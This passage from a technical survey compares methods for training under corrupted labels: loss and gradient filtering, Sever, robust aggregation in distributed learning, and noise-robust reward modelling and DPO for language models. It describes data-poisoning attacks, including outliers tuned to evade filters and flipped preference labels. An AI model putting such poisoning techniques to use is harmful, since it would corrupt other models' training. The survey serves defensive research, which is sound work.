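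In a single network, ranking by gradient instead of loss added 12.5 points on CIFAR-10 under pair-flip noise but only 2 under symmetric noise. The term $\|\mathbf p\|^2$ probably explains the difference. Suppose an image of a cat is mislabelled "dog", and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 and "dog" 0.45. The wrong label has a loss of 0.80 and a squared gradient length of 0.605. A hard but correctly labelled image, with a probability of 0.3 for its label and the rest spread evenly over the other nine classes, has a loss of 1.20 and a squared gradient length of 0.544. A loss filter drops the correct label first, while PRL(L) drops the wrong one first. Under symmetric noise, the network gives most wrong labels such low probabilities that both filters drop them.

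On CIFAR-10, adding a second network helped about as much as changing the ranking, and doing both helped only slightly more than doing either alone. On CIFAR-100 with pair-flip noise, changing the ranking helped more than adding a second network.

These figures compare ranking rules, but they are well below the best accuracy available even at the time. DivideMix had already done far better on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise in 2020. The leading filters haven't generally switched to gradient ranking. For example, Jo-SNC, which Sun and colleagues published in January 2026, ranks examples in the same order as cross-entropy.

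Liu and colleagues also compared the two forms of gradient ranking on a 32-layer network with 50% symmetric noise. PRL(L) was clearly more accurate than PRL(G). They see this as support for their theory, in which the PRL(G) bound grows with the number of parameters. PRL(G) may also have done worse because J(x) adds variation to its ranking that is unrelated to the labels.

### Regression results

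The regression experiments, which used the facial-feature task described earlier, show larger gains. With 40% of the training targets corrupted, the values of R² were:

| Corrupted targets | Ordinary training | Huber loss | PRL(L), the same as a loss filter here | PRL(G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false linear rule | −32.22 | −2.53 | 0.847 | 0.857 |
| Reversed signs | 0.193 | 0.379 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
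| Random numbers | 0.656 | 0.825 | 0.878 | 0.876 |
| Coordinates of other features | 0.556 | 0.642 | 0.870 | 0.863 |

Huber loss limits how much each badly fitted example can influence the network, but keeps all of them in training. It helped much less than dropping examples when the corrupted targets followed a consistent pattern. PRL(L), which ranks examples by loss, and PRL(G), which ranks them by gradient, differed by at most 0.01. The table is therefore good evidence for filtering in this task, but not for ranking by gradient instead of loss.

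The task was also easier than training a deep network from scratch on corrupted targets. Liu and colleagues first trained an image network on 162,770 photographs with correct coordinates, then used it to turn each of 19,962 other photographs into 512 features. The corrupted targets affected only a small three-layer network trained on those features. This setup is closer to the linear setting, where trimming by loss has strong guarantees.

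### Misjudging the corruption rate

PRL(L) and loss filtering both need an estimate of ε to decide how many examples to drop. Under squared loss, underestimating ε removes the guarantee. Suppose a batch of 100 examples contains ten corrupted targets, each with an error of 1,000, and the filter drops nine examples. The remaining corrupted target can shift the average of the 91 kept gradients by about 11C, even if the clean errors are tiny. Under cross-entropy, one remaining corrupted label can shift the average by only about 0.016C.

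Two of the six settings in which Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong estimate appeared earlier. In the other four, test accuracy in per cent was:

| Data and noise | 10 points too few | Correct rate | 10 points too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 69.2 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100, pair-flip 45% | 32.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 37.7 | 40.6 | 43.9 |
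| CIFAR-100, symmetric 70% | 24.4 | 27.3 | 28.2 |

Dropping too few examples lowered accuracy in all six settings, and dropping too many raised it in five. Always overestimating the corruption rate would still be unsafe, because dropping too many examples made Shen and Sanghavi's iterative trimming worse than ordinary training when noise was low.

One remedy is to estimate the share of poisoned examples during filtering. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tests this on 26 poisoned regression datasets with iTrim, which estimates the share and then trims by loss. iTrim outperformed Trim, a version with a preset share, especially when the preset share was far from the true one.

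The simplified version of Sever also needs the corruption rate, ε. In their regression experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues removed a share ε/2 of the examples in each of four rounds, for a total of up to twice as many examples as the attacker had added. They used the same number of rounds and the same removal rate for the competing filters.

### Gradient length and gradient direction

PRL(L) and PRL(G) rank examples by the length of a gradient, while Sever looks for a direction that many suspicious gradients share. The experiments by Diakonikolas and colleagues show how much the direction can matter, because they compared Sever with two filters that ranked examples by gradient length, one using the length itself and the other using the distance from the average gradient. A third filter ranked examples by loss.

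On the Enron emails, the attacker added poisoned examples amounting to 1% of the data. Sever's highest test error under any attack was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the competitors and 3% for a model trained on clean data. On a drug-discovery dataset with 10% added outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the competitors and 1.23 without outliers. Most competitors did worse than no filtering because they removed mostly good examples, which increased the outliers' influence.

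Diakonikolas and colleagues had designed the outliers in the drug data to get past the competing filters, but when they tuned the attack against Sever instead, Sever's error stayed fairly small. In a synthetic two-class task, the error after loss filtering exceeded 30% when the attacker added only 1.5% outliers. Sever's error was at most 9.05% under the attacks most effective against it, compared with 5.8% on clean data.

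Gradient length failed for the spam classifier because the classifier was a support vector machine. In such a model, a badly fitted example has a gradient equal to plus or minus its input, so the gradient's length depends only on the email's word counts, not on how badly the label fits.

These are strong results for Sever, but they don't carry over directly to wrong labels in deep networks, because the models were linear and the attackers could write new inputs as well as choose labels. The results also don't support PRL(G), which uses nearly the same ranking rule as one of the competitors that failed, but applies it during training instead of afterwards.

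### Later comparisons

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) compares Sever with trimming by loss on an image task. The attacker targets one group of similar faces in a gender classifier and adds mislabelled photographs from that group. The classifier trains only the last layer of a large pretrained network. Both defences knew the exact number of poisoned examples and could run for up to five rounds. The table averages the results for four groups and gives the increase in error within the targeted group, in percentage points:

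| Poisoned examples, relative to the size of the group | No defence | Trimming by loss | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 13.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Equal | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Double | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |

Trimming and Sever each did better in six of the 12 tests, and both roughly halved the damage on average. The paper also describes a small logistic-regression example in which 30 poisoned points outnumber the 20 genuine ones in their group. Trimming removes the genuine points and makes the damage worse, and Sever gives similar results.

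A different kind of test measures only how well a score finds wrong labels. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, compared 13 scores, including the loss, GraNd and EL2N, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using two types of network and three runs per setting. GraNd is based on the length of the full gradient, as in PRL(G). EL2N, which PRL(L) uses to rank examples, is the length of the difference between prediction and label. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) describes EL2N as a proxy for the size of the gradient.

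Gradient scores such as GraNd did well when few examples were corrupted, but at higher rates they did clearly worse than simpler scores that took less compute. The best general-purpose scores, including the average margin described earlier, tracked the network's confidence over the course of training. The loss ranked examples more consistently from run to run than the gradient scores did. Seedat and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between scores of the same broad type. Every score became less reliable as the corruption rate approached one half.

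Better detection doesn't always improve training, because a missed wrong label can have a small gradient. But neither comparison shows a consistent advantage for gradient control, and neither tests Sever or PRL(L) as a defence for a deep network trained from scratch.

### When plain averaging does better

In distributed learning, many workers, such as phones or hospital computers, compute gradients on their own data and send them to a server. The server can average the gradients or use a robust aggregator, which limits the influence of unusual ones. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that plain averaging can be the better choice when the poisoned workers differ from the others only in their labels.

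Let δ be the share of poisoned workers. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average, and let A be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and that same average. In the plain mean, the poisoned workers have a total weight of δ, so they move it by at most δA. A robust aggregator has an error of at most ρξ, where ρ depends on the rule and can't be below the smaller of 1 and δ/(1 − 2δ). Over a long training run, the average squared clean gradient is therefore bounded as follows:

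$$\text{plain mean: } O(\delta^2A^2)\qquad\qquad \text{robust aggregator: } O(\rho^2\xi^2)$$

If poisoned workers could send any numbers, A would have no limit and the plain mean would have no useful guarantee. If they can change only labels, A stays bounded, much as the shift in the average gradient stays below √2·εC. Peng and colleagues prove that A is bounded for linear classifiers with cross-entropy and find the same in experiments with neural networks.

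When each honest worker has examples of only one class, honest gradients differ from one another about as much as poisoned ones do, so A and ξ are of the same order. The plain mean then has an error of order δ²ξ². Peng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better order unless it knows which workers are poisoned. They also give bounds for two robust aggregators, centred clipping and the trimmed mean. The bound for centred clipping is of order δξ², which is ten times larger than the plain mean's at δ = 10% if we ignore constants. The bound for the trimmed mean has the same order as the plain mean's when δ is small, but it has an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², which grows without limit as δ approaches one half. These are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove that a robust aggregator does worse in every case.

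Suppose only one of ten workers has photographs of trucks. For one parameter, that worker sends a gradient of 9, and the other eight honest workers and one poisoned worker send 0. The honest average is 1 and the plain mean is 0.9. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and returns 0, so it loses the only gradient with information about trucks. Loss filters discard examples of rare classes in a similar way.

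Peng and colleagues tested ten workers, one of them poisoned, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When each worker had data from only one class, the plain mean was the most accurate method in every task, though no method matched training without an attack. When the data were spread evenly across workers, most methods came close to the attack-free result, but the plain mean was noticeably worse than the robust aggregators for a linear classifier on MNIST. Robust aggregation is therefore more useful when workers have similar data.

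### Assumptions, promises and costs

None of the guarantees below bounds the test error of a deep network. The rows for ordinary training and small-loss selection use the bounds derived above. All the rows for deep networks trained on one machine, except Sever's, assume cross-entropy.

| Method | Main assumptions | Promise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Only labels are corrupt, and C is bounded | Clean gradient of order εC | None |
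| Small-loss selection, one network | As above, and the filter drops at least as many examples as there are wrong labels in each batch | Clean gradient of order εCk | Little beyond computing the losses |
| PRL(L) | The same as for small-loss selection | The same order, with a slightly smaller constant | About 1.5 times the training time |
| PRL(G) | Clean gradients have a length of order √d, for d parameters | Clean gradient of order ε√d | About 4 times the training time |
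| Sever | Clean gradients vary little in every direction, and there are many examples per parameter | Clean gradient of order √ε, even if inputs are corrupt | Extra passes through the data, and retraining after each round |
| Iterative trimming, linear regression | Low corruption rate, well-conditioned features | Parameters close to the true ones | Repeated refitting |
| Plain mean across workers | Poisoned workers change only labels | Clean gradient of order δA | None |
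| Robust aggregators across workers | Fewer than half of the workers are poisoned, or fewer still for some rules | Clean gradient of order ρξ | Extra computation on the server, and possible loss of rare data |

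## Corrupted preference labels and fine-tuning data in language models

Most experiments so far have used image classifiers, which choose one label from a short list. Developers train language models on two other kinds of target. A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt is better, and is corrupted if it marks the worse one as better. A reference answer is text that the model learns to reproduce word by word, and is corrupted if it is wrong. Developers filter both by loss, but loss identifies corrupted preference labels more reliably than corrupted reference answers.

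### The loss on a pair of answers

Preference labels can train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score and later guides the language model's training. The loss on a pair depends only on the margin m, the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss without a separate reward model. It divides an answer's probability under the language model being trained by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The answer's score is the logarithm of that ratio, multiplied by a constant β.

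The derivative of the loss with respect to m has size 1 − σ(m), which scales the pair's whole gradient:

| Margin m | Loss | Gradient factor 1 − σ(m) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Both columns fall as m rises, so filtering by loss and by loss-layer gradient drops the same pairs, as in any two-class problem. Filtering by a score based on the full gradient can drop different pairs. In a test on one small dataset, *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) found that gradient similarity was good at finding helpful training pairs but possibly worse at finding harmful ones.

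Flipping a label changes the sign of m, so the losses under the two labels differ by exactly the size of the margin. When the two answers have nearly equal scores, the loss is therefore almost no help in telling which label is right, as with the ambiguous images described earlier.

### Disagreement among annotators

Many preference pairs contain two responses of similar quality, and labellers often disagree about which is better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. If every pair had one right answer and labellers erred independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller got about 16% of pairs wrong.

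That calculation probably overstates the errors, because some disagreement is about whether either answer is better. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compared six people's verdicts on 120 pairs and excluded the person who agreed least with the others. The remaining five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose an answer.

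AI annotators show a similar pattern. In *MindTailor* (2026), pairs of AI judges gave the same verdict 66% to 76% of the time, and 82% to 91% of the time when neither called a tie. The paper cites corresponding figures of 63% and 81% for people. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), an AI judge matched the human majority on 81.3% of 400 pairs of replies from AI caregiving agents.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why annotators disagree. Annotators had clearly conflicting preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, two collections of about 10,000 pairs each. The study examined 50 such pairs from each collection and allowed several causes per pair. The length and detail of the answers contributed to the disagreement in 38% and 44% of cases, while mistakes in the answers contributed in only 14% and 24%. An annotator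 who chooses a short answer because they prefer brevity hasn't made an error, even if most annotators chose the long one.

A reward model's margin doesn't reliably identify these cases. On MultiPref, a large public reward model gave its favoured answer an average 84% chance of being preferred when annotators agreed, and 76% when most of them had judged the answers tied.

### How much one label can reveal

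The pairwise loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people choose between two answers with probabilities set by the difference in the answers' true scores. Under this model, an uncorrupted label can still mark the worse answer as better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 300,000 labels from this model, and 33.6% of them marked the answer with the lower true score as better.

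Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, work out what this means for detection. Suppose we know the true margin d exactly, and each label is as likely to have been flipped as not. Any test based on one label per pair then errs with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This falls from 50% at a margin of 0 to 12% at 2 and 1% at 4.6. Margins must be about log n to classify every label correctly in a set of n pairs, which is 9.9 for 20,000 pairs.

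Real flip rates are usually below one half, which makes a contradicting label more likely to be genuine. By Bayes' rule, if a share ε of labels has been flipped, the odds that a label against the better answer is one of them are

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{|d|}$$

When 20% of labels are flipped, flipped labels make up only 40% of the contradicting labels at a margin of 1, and 65% at a margin of 2. Even with exact margins, a filter that dropped every contradicting label at a margin of 1 would therefore remove more genuine judgements than flipped ones.

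Some researchers want to keep those judgements. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a set of reward models so that the share of models favouring an answer matches the share of annotators who favour it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) treats disagreement as potentially valid, not just as measurement error. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the usual filter. To train a reward model for a minority group, it drops the group's labels that agree with a general reward model and keeps those that contradict it.

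### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

One way to handle flipped labels is to change the loss on all pairs without judging any of them. If each label flips independently with a known probability ε, *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) replaces the loss ℓ(m) with

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss under the original label, because the terms in ℓ(−m) cancel. An older method, conservative DPO, adds ε·ℓ(−m) instead of subtracting it, which introduces a bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%, and notes that the formula fails at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

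Differentiating the three losses shows how they treat individual pairs. With ε = 20%, the push towards a larger margin is:

| Margin | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| Very large | 0 | −0.20 | 0.33 |

Robust DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels disagree with the model's preferences, whereas loss-based filtering would drop them. It relies on the effects of flipped and unflipped labels cancelling out across similar pairs, which fails when the network can memorise each pair separately. The robust loss also has no lower limit. At a flip rate of 20%, it falls by about one-third of a unit for every unit added to a large margin. Long training on a finite dataset therefore isn't guaranteed to be safe, even though the loss is unbiased.

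### Down-weighting and reversing pairs

RW-DPO, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, gives each pair a weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the observed label as

$$w\,\sigma(m)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

Giving a preference pair a weight of 1 is ordinary DPO, a weight of ½ makes the pair uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses its label. The method first trains the model with DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. A penalty keeps a weight at exactly 1 unless the model's predictions contradict the label strongly enough.

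*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), introduced two months earlier, mixes three losses for each preference pair. One reinforces the label, one reverses it, and one pulls the margin towards zero, as if the pair were a tie. The weight on each loss depends on how far the pair's margin is from a running average.

Luo and colleagues compared these methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 19,852 pairs, flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. They used a reward model to score the results on 2,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against DPO trained on the original labels, averaged over three runs. They gave robust and conservative DPO the true flip rate.

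| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The two methods that treat pairs individually did much better than a correction based on the exact flip rate, but this isn't good evidence that they recognise flipped labels. The share of PLC-DPO's correction that fell on flipped pairs was 10%, 20% and 30% at the three flip rates, as random placement would give. For RW-DPO the share was higher, at 26% to 51%, yet the two methods had almost the same win rates. Both also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. They may be correcting errors already in the data, but part of the gain probably comes from regularisation, as with the random weights that worked well on CIFAR-10.

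Cho and colleagues report better detection, with PLC-DPO giving a flipped pair a higher reversal weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time when 20% of labels were flipped. Removing the option to reverse labels lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, which supports including it. Removing the warm-up and the rule that limits uncertain corrections lowered the win rate to 48.9%, below ordinary DPO. The tie weight rose only slightly with human disagreement, averaging 0.081 on pairs where annotators were unanimous and 0.100 on pairs that most annotators had called ties.

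RW-DPO was far better at finding flips in a simulation with a linear model than in the language model. In the simulation, where only pairs with true margins of at least 3.5 had flipped labels, it flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the other pairs. Trimming by loss did about as well, flagging 94% and 0.4%. In the language model, RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flips, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped pairs. Luo and colleagues prove that their method can recover flips, but their theorems cover only linear models with margins that grow faster than log n, which excludes the settings they used for the language model.

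Other methods set the weight differently. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses the answers' lengths and the margin to estimate the probability that a pair's label was flipped. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that Dr. DPO, an earlier robust method, doesn't remove a flipped pair's influence even as the model's margin against the label grows without limit.

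### Small-loss selection for reward models

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) presents Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), which applies Co-teaching to two reward models. Each model selects 70% or 80% of each batch for the other to train on. CRM also orders the pairs in each epoch from large margins to small ones, so that the two models learn at a similar pace.

The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' preferences. Accuracy on RewardBench, a separate set of answer pairs, was as follows, in per cent:

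| Training | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Robust DPO's loss correction | 74.0 | 69.2 | 62.8 |
| One model, filtering by its own loss | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Ordering without filtering | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Two models without ordering | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| CRM | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

CRM's lead over a single self-filtering model fits the earlier account of self-confirmation. But CRM gained 11.1 points over ordinary training with no labels flipped and 9.9 points with 40% flipped, so removing the injected errors can't explain most of the gain. Ordering the pairs without dropping any produced 7.1 of those 9.9 points. On HH-RLHF's own test pairs, CRM's gain with 40% flipped was only 1.1 points.

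Loss identified flipped pairs well here. When 40% of pairs were flipped, flips made up 78% of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss under an ordinary reward model, and 83% under CRM. CRM's second model and ordering therefore improved detection only modestly.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Co-teaching helped only slightly. They trained small networks on fixed features to score single answers, after flipping labels at rates that varied with the input. On three datasets, Co-teaching raised R² from 0.09 to 0.12, from 0.40 to 0.42 and from 0.64 to 0.67. Their method, SelectiveRM, reached 0.31, 0.46 and 0.77. It excludes a fixed share of examples, choosing those whose labels fit poorly with the predictions for similar answers. They warn that SelectiveRM may fail if an adversary's errors look like a consistent pattern.

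Pan and colleagues also used Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, to estimate how many labels in public datasets are wrong. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The two higher figures may mean that the preferences are hard to predict rather than wrong, because a classifier that guessed at random between two labels would contradict half of them.

### Flipping labels by vote

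Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF in different random orders and averaged their margins for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. To check the scores, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs:

| Validation pairs | Original label agrees with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 500 with the lowest average margins | 16.4% |
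| Margins near zero | 54.4% |
| 500 with the highest average margins | 95.6% |

A reward model trained only on the lowest-margin pairs did worse than chance on the validation set. Flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest margins and retraining improved accuracy, so those pairs contained information that a filter would discard. Flipping is riskier for pairs with margins near zero, where GPT-4 agreed with the original label about half the time. GPT-4 is also an imperfect check because it may share the reward models' biases, such as favoring longer answers.

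Human labels can provide a more independent check. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs. People verified a small part of them, using search engines and running code where needed, and language models labelled similar pairs using those judgements as examples. To select from the rest, they checked the existing labels against two reward models, one trained only on human-verified pairs. They kept 26 million pairs, and their 8-billion-parameter model beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks. This process also uses margins, but it doesn't depend only on a model trained on the suspect labels.

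### The loss on a reference answer

For imitation, the usual score is the average loss over the T tokens, or word pieces, of the answer:

$$\ell=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of this average, so it ranks answers in the same order. An image has one correct label, but a question can have thousands of correct answers in different words, and the model has to divide its probability among them. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia:

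| Answer | Loss on each token | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 20-token sentence | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Same sentence with the wrong city | 4.6 on the city, 0.1 on the other 19 | 0.33 |
| Correct sentence of 20 tokens in an unusual style | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Correct one-token answer | 1.2 | 1.20 |

A filter that drops the examples with the highest loss can remove unusual correct answers before wrong ones. When a single token makes a long answer false, the high loss on that token is averaged with the low loss on many easy tokens, so the filter can miss the error. A correct fact that the model hasn't learned can also have as high a loss as a false claim, so the filter can discard facts that may be the most useful to train on.

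Some questions make the score meaningless. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gives the example of "Which of the following is true?" with the options removed. The correct option then has a very high perplexity because the question contains no information about it.

### Tests of filtering by loss and perplexity

Practitioners disagree about which end of the loss ranking to remove. *TailSFT* (2026) fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, and at each step drops some of the examples whose loss has fallen furthest since the start. Using the change in loss partly corrects for differences in length and style between examples. But the rule keeps the examples that the model is slowest to fit, so if many answers were wrong, it would tend to favour the wrong ones.

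*SynthCoder* (2025) drops the 5% of code examples with the highest perplexity, as more likely to be wrong, and the 5% with the lowest, as already learned. *P²-DPO* (2026) similarly keeps only preference pairs whose margins fall in the central 95%.

Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test on answers known to be wrong, in *Corrupted but Not Broken*. They fine-tuned models to answer questions about images, using 100,000 examples in which GPT-4o had replaced up to 60% of the answers with incorrect ones. They then tried to use low perplexity to select the correct answers from a set in which half were wrong. When the model had trained on data with the same corruption rate and the filter kept a quarter of the correct answers, fewer than 70% of the selected answers were correct. At that rate, a filter that kept 12,500 correct answers would also keep more than 5,300 wrong ones.

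Perplexity became less reliable for separating correct answers from wrong ones as the share of wrong answers in training rose, because training lowers the loss on wrong answers too. Asking the same model whether each answer was correct worked much better, and over 90% of the answers selected this way were correct. This advantage largely disappeared in a model with half a billion parameters. The larger models were better at this check after training on some wrong answers than after training only on correct ones.

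Such a strict selection can be enough because the damage was largely reversible. Training with 60% wrong answers lowered the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 61.7 to 39.1. Disabling the 1.4% of parameters most specific to wrong answers raised it to 57.1, close to the 59.3 the model reached when trained on 40,000 correct answers alone. Further training on as few as 20,000 correct answers also improved the corrupted models.

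Perplexity filtering also has uneven effects on the much larger datasets used for pretraining. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The score on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, rose from 6.7 to 16.9, but the score on a bracket-matching task fell from 13.0 to 0.6. A plausible reason is that text full of symbols has high perplexity even when it contains no errors, so the filter removes examples a model needs to learn such tasks.
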